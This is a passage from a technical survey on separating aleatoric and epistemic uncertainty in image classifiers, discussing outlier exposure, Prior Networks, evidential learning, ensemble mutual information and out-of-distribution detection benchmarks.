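With only two classes, 1 and 7, the hasty stroke gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 because it is ambiguous, and the shoe gets the same probabilities because they are its training target, so no function of the output can tell the two inputs apart. With ten classes, the stroke still gets 0.5 for two classes, while the shoe gets 0.1 for all ten, so entropy can separate them (0.69 for the stroke and 2.30 for the shoe). But, as with SNGP's formula, an image that looks like a clear 7 can get the same confidence as the stroke (0.5 when $r = 0.44$), and an input that could equally well be any of the ten digits gets the same output as the shoe.

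Guénais and colleagues raise this objection to all training with high-entropy targets. The problem has little effect on results for benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, which contain few ambiguous images, so the AUROC improvements on these benchmarks do not show whether a method can separate the two uncertainties.

### A "none of these" class

Adding an output for outliers keeps $r$ separate. The loss for an outlier is then $-\ln q_{K+1}(x')$, and the ideal output is

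$$q_k(x) = r\, p(k \mid x) \ \text{ for } k \le K, \qquad q_{K+1}(x) = 1 - r$$

The image that looks like a clear 7 now gets 0.44 for class 7 and 0.56 for the extra class, while the stroke still gets 0.5 each for 1 and 7. Dividing the first $K$ outputs by their sum recovers the ordinary class probabilities, so a user can see both kinds of uncertainty.

The formula applies only where there are training images or outliers. Elsewhere both densities are zero and the network extrapolates. Rashid and colleagues' squared logit fixes this for inputs far enough from the training data.

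The evidence on how well the extra class detects outliers is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues report that outlier exposure improves classifiers with an extra class, but that these classifiers still perform worse than an ordinary softmax classifier trained towards uniform outputs on outliers. But Rashid and colleagues found that an ordinary extra class accounted for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different networks and outliers, and neither tested on ambiguous data, where the extra class should have its main advantage.

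### A distribution over class probabilities

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, keep the $K$ outputs but interpret them differently. The network computes a positive number $\alpha_k = e^{s_k}$ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities $\mu = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K)$:

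$$p(\mu) \propto \prod_k \mu_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

The distribution concentrates around its mean as the precision $\alpha_0$ grows. Its mean for class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, the softmax probability. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on these ratios, so it does not constrain $\alpha_0$. The logarithm of $\alpha_0$ is the negative energy at $T = 1$, so a Prior Network is trained to control the quantity that the energy score uses without such training.

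A Dirichlet acts like an infinite ensemble, and its mutual information has a closed form:

$$I = -\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\left[\ln\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0} - \psi(\alpha_k + 1) + \psi(\alpha_0 + 1)\right]$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. For large $x$, $\psi(x)$ is close to $\ln x$. The table compares three outputs for a three-class problem, with entropy and mutual information in nats.

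| $\alpha$ | Prediction | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (148, 1, 1) | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| (50, 50, 50) | one third each | 1.10 | 0.007 |
| (1, 1, 1) | one third each | 1.10 | 0.265 |

The Dirichlet parameters (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1) give identical softmax outputs, with each class at one third. With (50, 50, 50), the probability of each class has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the distribution is concentrated where the three classes are about equally likely. With (1, 1, 1), the standard deviation is 0.24, and every list of class probabilities is equally plausible. Entropy separates the clear input from the other two, and mutual information separates the unfamiliar input, (1, 1, 1), from the other two.

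Malinin and Gales train the network to output a sharp Dirichlet near the correct class for training images and a flat one, with every $\alpha_k = 1$, for outliers. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's Dirichlet is from the target. On points from three overlapping Gaussian classes, the entropy of a small Prior Network's predicted class probabilities was high both where the classes overlapped and far from the data. The differential entropy of its Dirichlet, which measures how spread out the distribution over $\mu$ is, was low throughout the data, including the overlap, and high outside it.

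A Prior Network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 98.2% using entropy, 98.2% using mutual information and 98.5% using differential entropy. An ordinary network reached 90.8% using entropy. Training on outliers accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the choice of score hardly matters when the images are unambiguous.

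Malinin and Gales then added strong noise to the MNIST digits in both training and testing to make them ambiguous, and used Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, as the OOD set. The AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. The AUROC of the Prior Network's differential entropy was still 99.8%, but that of its mutual information fell to 22.3%, far below chance.

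The loss can cause this reversal. Suppose an ambiguous digit gets each of three labels equally often, with Dirichlet targets (980, 10, 10), (10, 980, 10) and (10, 10, 980). The Dirichlet with the lowest average loss is about (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which puts most of its probability near the corners, where one class is almost certain. Its mutual information is 0.62, compared with 0.265 for an outlier's flat Dirichlet, so this score wrongly ranks the digit as more likely to be out of distribution. Differential entropy ranks them correctly, at −3.4 for the digit and −0.7 for the outlier.

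*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) reverses the direction of the divergence in the training loss. The best single Dirichlet is then the average of the three targets, (333, 333, 333), with a mutual information of 0.001. The output format can represent both uncertainties, but whether the network learns to use it that way depends on the loss.

### Where the outliers come from

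All these methods need outliers, and how well they work depends on which outliers are used. Hendrycks and colleagues tried distorting training images with noise, but the classifier soon memorized the pattern and detected other OOD images no better than before. They also compared real images with outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce realistic images while training against a second network. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 88.1% with ordinary training, 89.6% with generated outliers and 97.2% after fine-tuning on real ones.

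The variety of outliers matters more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes reached an average area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5%, compared with 85.1% for 30 classes and 85.3% for 50. Hendrycks and colleagues usually needed only about 1% of the 80 million pictures. In the text experiments, detection was weaker when the outliers differed from the training text in some superficial way, because the network could learn that cue alone. However, concentrating on the hardest outliers made the network slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

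Guénais and colleagues generate outliers at the edge of the data, so their method, BaCOUn, needs no second dataset. They first train a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps the training points to a Gaussian cloud. They pick random points on a thin shell around the cloud and map them back through the flow, which puts them around the edge of the real data. They then train a classifier with these points as an extra class and fit a Bayesian final layer, which represents a distribution over possible weights, to the classifier's features. They use mutual information as the epistemic score and average entropy as the aleatoric score.

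They tested BaCOUn on three overlapping Gaussian classes and compared it with Monte Carlo dropout.

| Region | BaCOUn, epistemic | BaCOUn, aleatoric | Dropout, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one class | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Where classes overlap | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Far outside the data | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.00001 |

BaCOUn's two scores peak in different regions, as they should, while dropout's uncertainty is lowest where it has no data. The result on real data was less clear. Guénais and colleagues trained on wines rated 5 or 7 and tested on other ratings. Compared with familiar wines, the epistemic score was only 36% higher for wines rated 3, 4, 8 or 9, but over seven times as high for artificial wines with one measurement shifted by about ten standard deviations. Wines rated 6 had a higher aleatoric score than familiar wines (0.39 against 0.31). This is reasonable because they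 resemble both training classes, but it also shows that an unseen class between two known ones can look like ordinary ambiguity.

*UQGAN* surrounds each class separately. Its generator works on the compressed codes of an autoencoder and produces points just outside each class. The classifier has one yes-or-no output per class, and each output learns to reject both the other classes and the generated points. The estimated probability that an input is in-distribution is

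$$P(\text{in} \mid x) = \sum_k c_k(x)\, \hat p(k \mid x)$$

where $c_k$ is the rescaled output for class $k$ and $\hat p$ the class probability that the method computes from all the outputs. The entropy of $\hat p$ measures boundary uncertainty.

These two estimates are not independent. If the classes are equally common and there are no generated points, a perfectly trained $c_k$ equals the class probability $p(k \mid x)$, so the sum becomes $\sum_k p(k \mid x)^2$. That is close to 1 for a clear 7 but only 0.5 for the hasty stroke, so the stroke appears half out-of-distribution. This is probably part of why UQGAN treats the two-moons boundary as OOD. Any information in the estimate beyond the class probabilities has to come from the generated points, which seem to help most with inputs that differ clearly from the training data. For a classifier trained on part of Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC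 was about 99% against house numbers and 59% against the held-out classes.

### When the outliers at test time are different

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests the extra class under harder conditions. A ResNet-18 learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and then had to detect the other 96 classes of CIFAR-100. This worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

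Two outlier classes are very few, and the experiments with 10 to 50 classes suggest that more variety would have helped. The outliers do not always have to resemble the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with photographs of all kinds as outliers, and it detected small icons such as emojis with an AUROC of 99.8%, up from 96.4%. But house numbers are such a narrow set that almost any picture lies outside it. The hamster is harder to detect because it shares features with a known class. The paper's broader objection, that a self-driving car will meet objects nobody thought to include in training, still applies.

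The same paper measures how outlier exposure affects accuracy. It compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of which was also trained with TIN-597, a set of other photographs, as outliers. The exposed network detected most sets of new classes better, though not MNIST digits. Its accuracy fell significantly on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and by over 10% on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed. These were corrupted CIFAR-10 images and images of the same classes from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10.

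The ideal solution would avoid this loss wherever $r$ is above zero, because adding the same amount to every class does not change which class leads. But when $r$ is 0.01, the lead is only about 0.01, and small training errors can reverse it. A network that learns to be unsure about everything unusual will be as unsure about a heavily blurred 7 as about a shoe, although it could have classified the 7 correctly.

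Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, chose $\lambda$ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible, and fine-tuned for only ten epochs, while the ResNet-18 trained with outliers for 100. The loss of accuracy therefore probably depends on how the training is done. But they did not check accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance, so their result does not rule out a similar loss on those.

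### Evidential training without outliers

Evidential deep learning networks also output a Dirichlet, but they are usually trained on in-distribution data alone. Sensoy and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2018. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) describes it as learning to form opinions while minimizing the divergence from a uniform Dirichlet. That penalty discourages the network from outputting more evidence than necessary. The precision $\alpha_0$ acts as a count of imaginary observations, so a low value means high epistemic uncertainty.

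In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues ask whether this count means what its name suggests. They compare evidential methods against a reference distribution, the spread of predictions from training the same model repeatedly on fresh datasets of the same size, and conclude that the methods do not reproduce it. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarizes their theorems, which cover three forms of the loss.

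The first form averages the Dirichlet before computing the loss. (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1) have the same average and therefore the same loss, so training has no unique solution. The second form computes the loss for each possible $\mu$ and then averages. For the log loss, the average is $\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y)$. If the three classes are equally likely, this is 1.5 for (1, 1, 1) and 1.105 for (50, 50, 50), and it keeps falling towards 1.099 as the precision grows. The best Dirichlet is therefore a single point with no epistemic uncertainty, no matter how little data there is.

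The third form adds the penalty for departing from the flat Dirichlet, with weight $\lambda$. According to the theorem, for any distribution of data there is some $\lambda$ for which the solution differs from the reference distribution. This is a fairly weak statement taken alone, since it leaves open that another $\lambda$ might work. But the solution for the log loss shows a more general problem. If the penalty applies to every training example, the best Dirichlet is

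$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\lambda}, \qquad \alpha_0 = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The engineer sets the precision through $\lambda$, so it isn't a count of observations. With three classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the precision is 103 whether the network has seen an input ten times or ten thousand times. Bayes' rule, starting from a flat Dirichlet, would give 13 in the first case and 10,003 in the second.

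Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that OOD detection needs only a ranking, so an unfaithful score can still be useful if it is higher for unfamiliar inputs. But the evidential loss doesn't enforce even that ranking, because all of its terms, including the penalty, apply only at training inputs. The precision at an unfamiliar input is whatever the network extrapolates. In Grefsrud and colleagues' two-dimensional test, evidential networks sometimes assigned almost no uncertainty to points far from the data. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) addresses the further question of how to calibrate such epistemic scores.

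## How well the two uncertainties separate when measured

The reference that Jürgens and colleagues used to judge evidential networks requires many fresh datasets, which are rarely available. Most researchers instead use a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017, and they have become the standard that single-network methods try to match. Because the networks can disagree, researchers can split the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts.

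### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members and member $m$ gives the class probabilities $p_m$. The ensemble's prediction is their average, $\bar p$, and the entropy of this average is the total entropy:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + I$$

The sum on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the members' entropies. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information. Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes $I$ as the average KL divergence between the members' predictions and the ensemble's, so $I$ is zero only when all members give the same probabilities.

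The table shows the split for two members and two classes, in nats.

| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Total entropy is the same in the last two rows, and the split tells them apart.

Bounds on entropy limit how well the two uncertainties can be separated. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) note in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that disagreement among $M$ ensemble members, measured by mutual information, can add at most $\ln M$ to the entropy. For five members that is 1.61, so inputs that are unfamiliar to different degrees may get the same value. Total entropy also cannot exceed $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, so an input with the highest possible expected entropy must have zero mutual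 information, as de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. If every member gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 for the shoe, the entire entropy of 2.30 counts as aleatoric, as it would for a perfectly ambiguous digit.

### Why a single network can rank inputs wrongly

The split makes precise the result by Mukhoti and colleagues that some members must be more confident where the ensemble disagrees more. If the total entropies of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, differ by at most $\epsilon$, and the mutual information is higher at $x_1$ by more than $\delta$, then some members have a lower entropy at $x_1$ than at $x_2$, by more than $\delta - \epsilon$ (their Proposition 5.2).

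This follows because expected entropy is total entropy minus mutual information, so it is lower at $x_1$ by more than $\delta - \epsilon$. Expected entropy is the average of the members' entropies, so at least one member's entropy must also be lower at $x_1$ by more than $\delta - \epsilon$.

Suppose the hasty stroke has a total entropy of 0.66 and a mutual information of 0.10, and an unfamiliar input has 0.69 and 0.40. The members' average entropy is then 0.56 for the stroke and 0.29 for the unfamiliar input, so at least one member is considerably more confident about the unfamiliar input. The proposition does not specify how many members are more confident, but there can be many. If all five members of an ensemble have an entropy of 0.56 on the stroke, at least three must have a lower entropy on the unfamiliar input, because three members at 0.56 or more would push the average above 0.29.

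The proposition applies only when the total entropies are similar. If the unfamiliar input has a much higher total entropy, $\epsilon$ exceeds $\delta$ and no member has to reverse the order. The proposition is therefore compatible with Pearce and colleagues' finding that softmax confidence detects unrelated images fairly well.

Total entropy can still be the better OOD score when the ID images contain little ambiguity. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, it did slightly better than mutual information on house numbers and CIFAR-100. On the harder ImageNet-O images, mutual information did better for all three architectures they tried. With ensembles of three ResNet-50 networks, mutual information had an AUROC of 55.5% and total entropy 51.2%, both too low for a useful detector.

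### Correlated estimates

In practice, expected entropy and mutual information tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 uncertainty methods, using pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SNGP, produce several predictions per image, so both measures can be computed. The rank correlation between the two measures is 1 when they rank the images identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On ImageNet it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

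Some correlation between the two uncertainties is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and networks therefore learn less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues measured each image's true ambiguity as the entropy of the labels several people gave it. This measure had a rank correlation of at most 0.45 with the methods' epistemic estimates, so the researchers attribute the remaining correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates to the methods.

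Votes from a few people are a rough measure of ambiguity, though, and this noise lowers any correlation with them. For nearly all the methods, the best estimate of ambiguity had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the same votes. Some epistemic estimates therefore matched human disagreement about as well as the scores chosen for that purpose. This is further evidence of poor separation, but it also means that the unavoidable correlation is probably higher than 0.45.

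The two estimates rise together for a geometric reason. Suppose two members learn the two-Gaussian classifier with slightly shifted boundaries, giving log-odds of $4x_1 + 0.5$ and $4x_1 - 0.5$. At $x_1 = 0$ the expected entropy is 0.66 and the mutual information is 0.030. At $x_1 = 1$ they are 0.10 and 0.002. The members' log-odds differ by the same amount in both places, but the softmax turns that difference into a larger gap in probability near the boundary. The mutual information there reflects real doubt about where the boundary lies, even though the input is familiar.

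Scores from different parts of a network can be much less correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between a Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network, and they suggest pairing the two. DDU similarly pairs softmax entropy with feature density.

However, their Mahalanobis score had an advantage because its developers' method fits a small detector to example OOD images, and the benchmark used the same kind of corrupted ImageNet photographs for fitting and testing. The score's lead disappeared when the corruption became one level more severe. DDU's density, which used no such examples, came last, with an AUROC of 67.5%. Each score also has to track its own kind of uncertainty, because low correlation alone is easy to achieve, and even a random number is uncorrelated with softmax entropy.

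### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues test separation by checking whether each estimate tracks its own kind of uncertainty, which they call consistency, and is unaffected by the other kind, which they call orthogonality. Consistency alone proves little, because a method that reported total entropy as both estimates would be consistent for both. They reject correlation between the estimates as a test because, if ambiguity and lack of data are correlated in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too.

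The true uncertainties can't be observed directly, so two experiments were each designed to change only one of them, with the loss of accuracy as a stand-in for the true change. The first varied the training set from 1% to 100% of the data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty. The second randomly shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples, which should affect only aleatoric uncertainty.

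The table gives the size of the correlation between each estimate and the loss of accuracy, for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet.

| What changes | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 0.947 (ideal 0) | 0.974 (ideal 1) |
| Label noise | 0.999 (ideal 1) | 0.015 (ideal 0) |

Mutual information behaved almost ideally. Expected entropy rose with label noise, as it should, but it also changed with the amount of data. On CIFAR-10 it generally rose as the training set grew, even though the labels were no noisier. This is probably because a network trained on few images can fit them perfectly and become overconfident, so its entropy is too low at first.

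The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error combines the four correlations into one score, their average distance from the ideal values. Zero is perfect, and reporting total entropy for both uncertainties would give about 0.5. The ImageNet ensemble scored 0.248. On four smaller datasets (CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, chemical measurements of wine and brain signals), ensembles averaged 0.434 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.460. The best method, Flipout, which randomly perturbs the weights of a layer, averaged 0.363. An alternative way of splitting uncertainty, in which the network predicts a variance for every logit, averaged between 0.507 and 0.729, which is no better than reporting total entropy for both.

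These correlations measure how consistently an estimate changes, not how much, so a tiny but steady drift in expected entropy would also give a value near 1. They also compare averages over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good averages do not guarantee good separation for individual inputs.

Pretraining made the separation worse. The error was 0.545 for three ResNet-18 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Mutual information was also much smaller, presumably because networks that start from the same weights disagree less. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, so pretraining may explain part of the correlation they found.

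*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar problem in networks that label every pixel. For nearly all the models, the epistemic estimates were much smaller than the aleatoric ones. Ensembles had a less severe version of the problem and also detected OOD images best. The paper's explanation is that dropout and similar methods draw all their variants from one training run, which limits how much the variants can differ.

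### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

The experiments with data size and label noise include no OOD inputs. In the two-dimensional tests by Grefsrud and colleagues, none of the neural-network methods, including ensembles, was consistently uncertain on OOD inputs.

Aldomà and colleagues took five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many of the CIFAR-10 images, and the house numbers did not have systematically higher mutual information. At a given expected entropy, test sets with more house numbers had lower average mutual information, whereas an epistemic score should be higher for them.

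This seems to contradict Mukhoti and colleagues, whose five-network ensemble separated the same two collections with an AUROC of 97.2% using mutual information. The results may differ because Aldomà and colleagues sorted the images by bounds on their total entropy before comparing them, so they roughly compared house numbers with the photographs that were hardest for the ensemble. The AUROC compares house numbers with all photographs, most of which are easy. Mutual information could then be high for house numbers mainly because their total entropy is high, and help little in telling a house number from an ambiguous photograph. Differences in training could also explain the gap.

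In the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, expected entropy almost always detected corrupted images better than mutual information. The best of the twelve methods was a shallow ensemble, which is one network with several final layers, but it did no better than an ordinary network when scored by mutual information instead of by whichever summary worked best. Some of expected entropy's success may be legitimate, however, because corruption blurs or obscures the object and so adds ambiguity as well as unfamiliarity.

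### Which classes the members disagree about

Mutual information is a single number, so it doesn't show which classes are in dispute. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide it among the classes. They approximate the entropy around the average prediction with a second-order Taylor expansion, which gives

$$I \approx \sum_k C_k, \qquad C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k}$$

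where $\mu_k$ and $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]$ are the mean and variance of the members' probabilities for class $k$. Suppose an eye scan could be healthy, mildly diseased or severely diseased. If two members split it 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6 between healthy and mild, each of those classes gets a $C_k$ of 0.01 and severe gets 0. If the members split it in the same way between healthy and severe, the mutual information is still 0.02, but half of it now belongs to the dangerous class.

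Dividing by $\mu_k$ matters for rare classes. A class with an average probability of 0.01 can have a variance of at most 0.0099, however much the members disagree, but its $C_k$ can reach 0.495.

A test of the score $C_k$ used 39,970 photographs of retinas, graded for diabetic eye disease, and a network that samples its weights 30 times per image. The system referred the images with the highest scores to a doctor, and risk was how often it labelled a serious case among the remaining images as safe. Averaged over different referral rates, risk was 34.7% lower with the $C_k$ of the serious grades than with mutual information. Some of this gain comes from the fact that $C_k$, unlike mutual information, was given information about which mistakes matter.

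The sum of the $C_k$ also had the highest AUROC in their OOD tests. When they trained the whole network with sampled weights, it was less sensitive than mutual information to added label noise. Both scores became much worse with transfer learning, in line with the results of de Jong and colleagues.

The approximation can fail when members strongly disagree. For predictions of 0.99 and 0.01, the sum is 0.48, about a quarter below the true mutual information of 0.637. Toure and Stephens provide a warning value based on how skewed the members' probabilities are, but the probabilities here are symmetric, so the value is zero and does not flag the error.

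### Calibrating the two parts separately

Temperature scaling adjusts an ensemble's total uncertainty with one constant. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, uses two. If $f_m$ are the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ their average over members, the new prediction is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2\, f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature, and $c_2$ scales the members' differences from their average. JUCAL sets both to minimize cross-entropy on held-out labelled data.

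Suppose a two-member ensemble gives log-odds of 1.9 and 2.1 for one input and 0.5 and 3.5 for another. The average is 2.0 for both inputs, but the confidence is 0.88 for the first and 0.80 for the second. With $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 3$, the confidence rises to 0.92 for the first input, where the members nearly agree, and falls to 0.52 for the second. A single temperature could not move the two confidences in opposite directions.

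Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of language models fine-tuned to classify text. Compared with existing calibration methods, it reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% and the size of the prediction sets needed to contain the correct label at a given rate by up to 20%. An ensemble of five models calibrated with JUCAL could outperform an ensemble of fifty calibrated with temperature scaling.

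The constants are the same for every input, so JUCAL can enlarge disagreement between models but not create it. At (10, 0) in the two-Gaussian example, where two slightly tilted models agree almost completely, only an extreme $c_2$ would lower the confidence. The held-out data are also in-distribution, so they can't show whether the chosen $c_2$ suits unfamiliar inputs.

### Disagreement over the terms

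Some researchers think these methods struggle because the terms are confused. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* separates the uncertainty a model has now from the uncertainty it would have after unlimited training data. The difference between them is what more data would remove. Mutual information only estimates this difference, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose five networks trained on a few examples all give a stroke a 0.9 probability of being a 1, and unlimited data would bring that to 0.5. The mutual information is zero because the networks agree, yet more data would rightly make them less certain, raising the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. Neither part of the split reflects this change.

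Bickford Smith and colleagues would define uncertainty as the loss one expects, given one's beliefs, from the best available action. With squared error as the loss, this is the variance, and with cross-entropy, it is the entropy. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, it is one minus the largest class probability, the quantity in Chow's rule. They still consider mutual information useful for choosing which examples to label, because it approximates how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

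*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) keeps the two terms but argues that current methods measure only part of epistemic uncertainty. A model can be wrong because its family of functions does not contain the truth, or because regularization (penalties and other limits that keep training from fitting noise) introduces a systematic error. The trained model also depends on the sample of training data and the random start, and the test inputs may come from a different distribution. An ensemble whose members share a training set varies only the random start.

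They demonstrate the effect of a systematic error with networks that predict a number along with its noise. The noise estimate absorbs the error:

$$\text{estimated variance} = \text{true noise variance} + (\text{systematic error})^2$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and every network is off by 0.3, the estimated noise variance is 0.10 instead of 0.01. In one synthetic example, the true curve wiggles rapidly in a region with almost no noise. An ensemble smoothed over the wiggles and estimated high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there.

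The same can happen to a classifier. If five over-regularized networks all give 0.7 where the true probability is 0.99, the expected entropy is 0.61 and the mutual information is zero, even though the error comes entirely from the networks. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that no estimate can be complete without access to the truth. This is a strong reason not to read mutual information as the amount of epistemic uncertainty, but a weaker objection to using it for ranking, which only requires higher scores for inputs that deserve more caution.

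But researchers disagree about which inputs those are. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) focuses on regret, which is how much worse a model's prediction is than the best possible one. For an ideal Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected regret under cross-entropy loss. The best OOD score is instead the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density at the input. At (10, 0), this ratio can be very large even though a classifier with the correct log-odds has no regret there.

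Researchers compared 14 methods on datasets in which several people had labelled every image, which gave them a reference for the best possible prediction. On CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with many labels per image, the methods' ranking by regret differed largely from their rankings by OOD detection and active learning. Some methods were near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. Rankings on the same task were stable across repeated training runs, so chance does not explain the differences.

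For a system that may decline to answer, Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule uses both kinds of uncertainty with adjustable weights. If $A$ is the loss that even the best predictor would suffer and $E$ is the regret, the system should answer when

$$(1-\lambda)A(x) + \lambda E(x) \le \tau$$

with $\lambda$ between one half and one. At one half, the rule limits the total loss, as Chow's does. At one, it limits only the regret. An input with $A = 0.3$ and $E = 0.05$ is the riskier one at $\lambda = 0.5$, while an input with $A = 0.05$ and $E = 0.2$ is riskier once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.625. Neither term measures whether the input is out of distribution.

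Aldomà and colleagues therefore propose adding a third category, domain uncertainty, based on the density of the inputs, $p(x)$. This is much like Dubuisson and Masson's density test, but Grathwohl and colleagues found that the density of photographs is hard to estimate.

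## Whether a classifier's features hold the needed information

Most of the scores described so far are computed from the feature vectors or logits of a network trained only to separate its own classes. If the network has discarded the information that distinguishes a shoe from those classes, no score computed from its features can recover it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues at New York University and Capital One, argues that this problem is built into the approach and has no easy fix.

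In one of their examples, a classifier trained only on cars and trucks needs just enough features to tell the two apart. If a dog happens to match some of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a truck. Dogs are easy to distinguish from vehicles, but the training doesn't reward the network for learning how.

Neither distance in feature space nor uncertainty about the label measures whether an input comes from another distribution. The NYU researchers conclude that some errors are irreducible, but such errors can have different causes. The features may lack the needed information, they may contain it in directions that the score does not emphasize, or the score may be responding to ambiguity. Only the first cause prevents every score based on those features from identifying out-of-distribution inputs.

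### Does training remove the information?

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give the claim about missing information the form of a theorem. They treat an input as two independent parts. The class features $x_y$ determine the label, and the domain features $x_d$ show what sort of image it is, for example that it is an X-ray. All the training images come from one domain. The network is assumed to minimize

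$$L = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

where $I(a; b)$ is the amount of information that $a$ gives about $b$, $z$ is the feature vector and $\beta$ sets a trade-off. The first term penalizes keeping information about the input, and the second rewards keeping information about the label. In a single-domain training set $x_d$ says nothing about the label, so keeping any of it raises the penalty without earning a reward. The best feature vector that still determines the label therefore has $I(x_d; z) = 0$.

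The weak premise is that training penalizes a network for keeping information it doesn't need to predict the label. Cross-entropy includes no such penalty, so a network that kept the whole image could reach the same loss. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not happen in practice.

The experiments used eleven narrow datasets, such as slides of colon tissue, satellite images and playing cards. A third of the classes in each dataset were held out as unfamiliar images from the same domain, and images from other domains came from unrelated collections. The table gives the FPR@95 for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, averaged over ten of the datasets. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without labels on 142 million varied images.

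| Score | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance in frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest-neighbour distance in the classifier | 64.3% | 2.5% |

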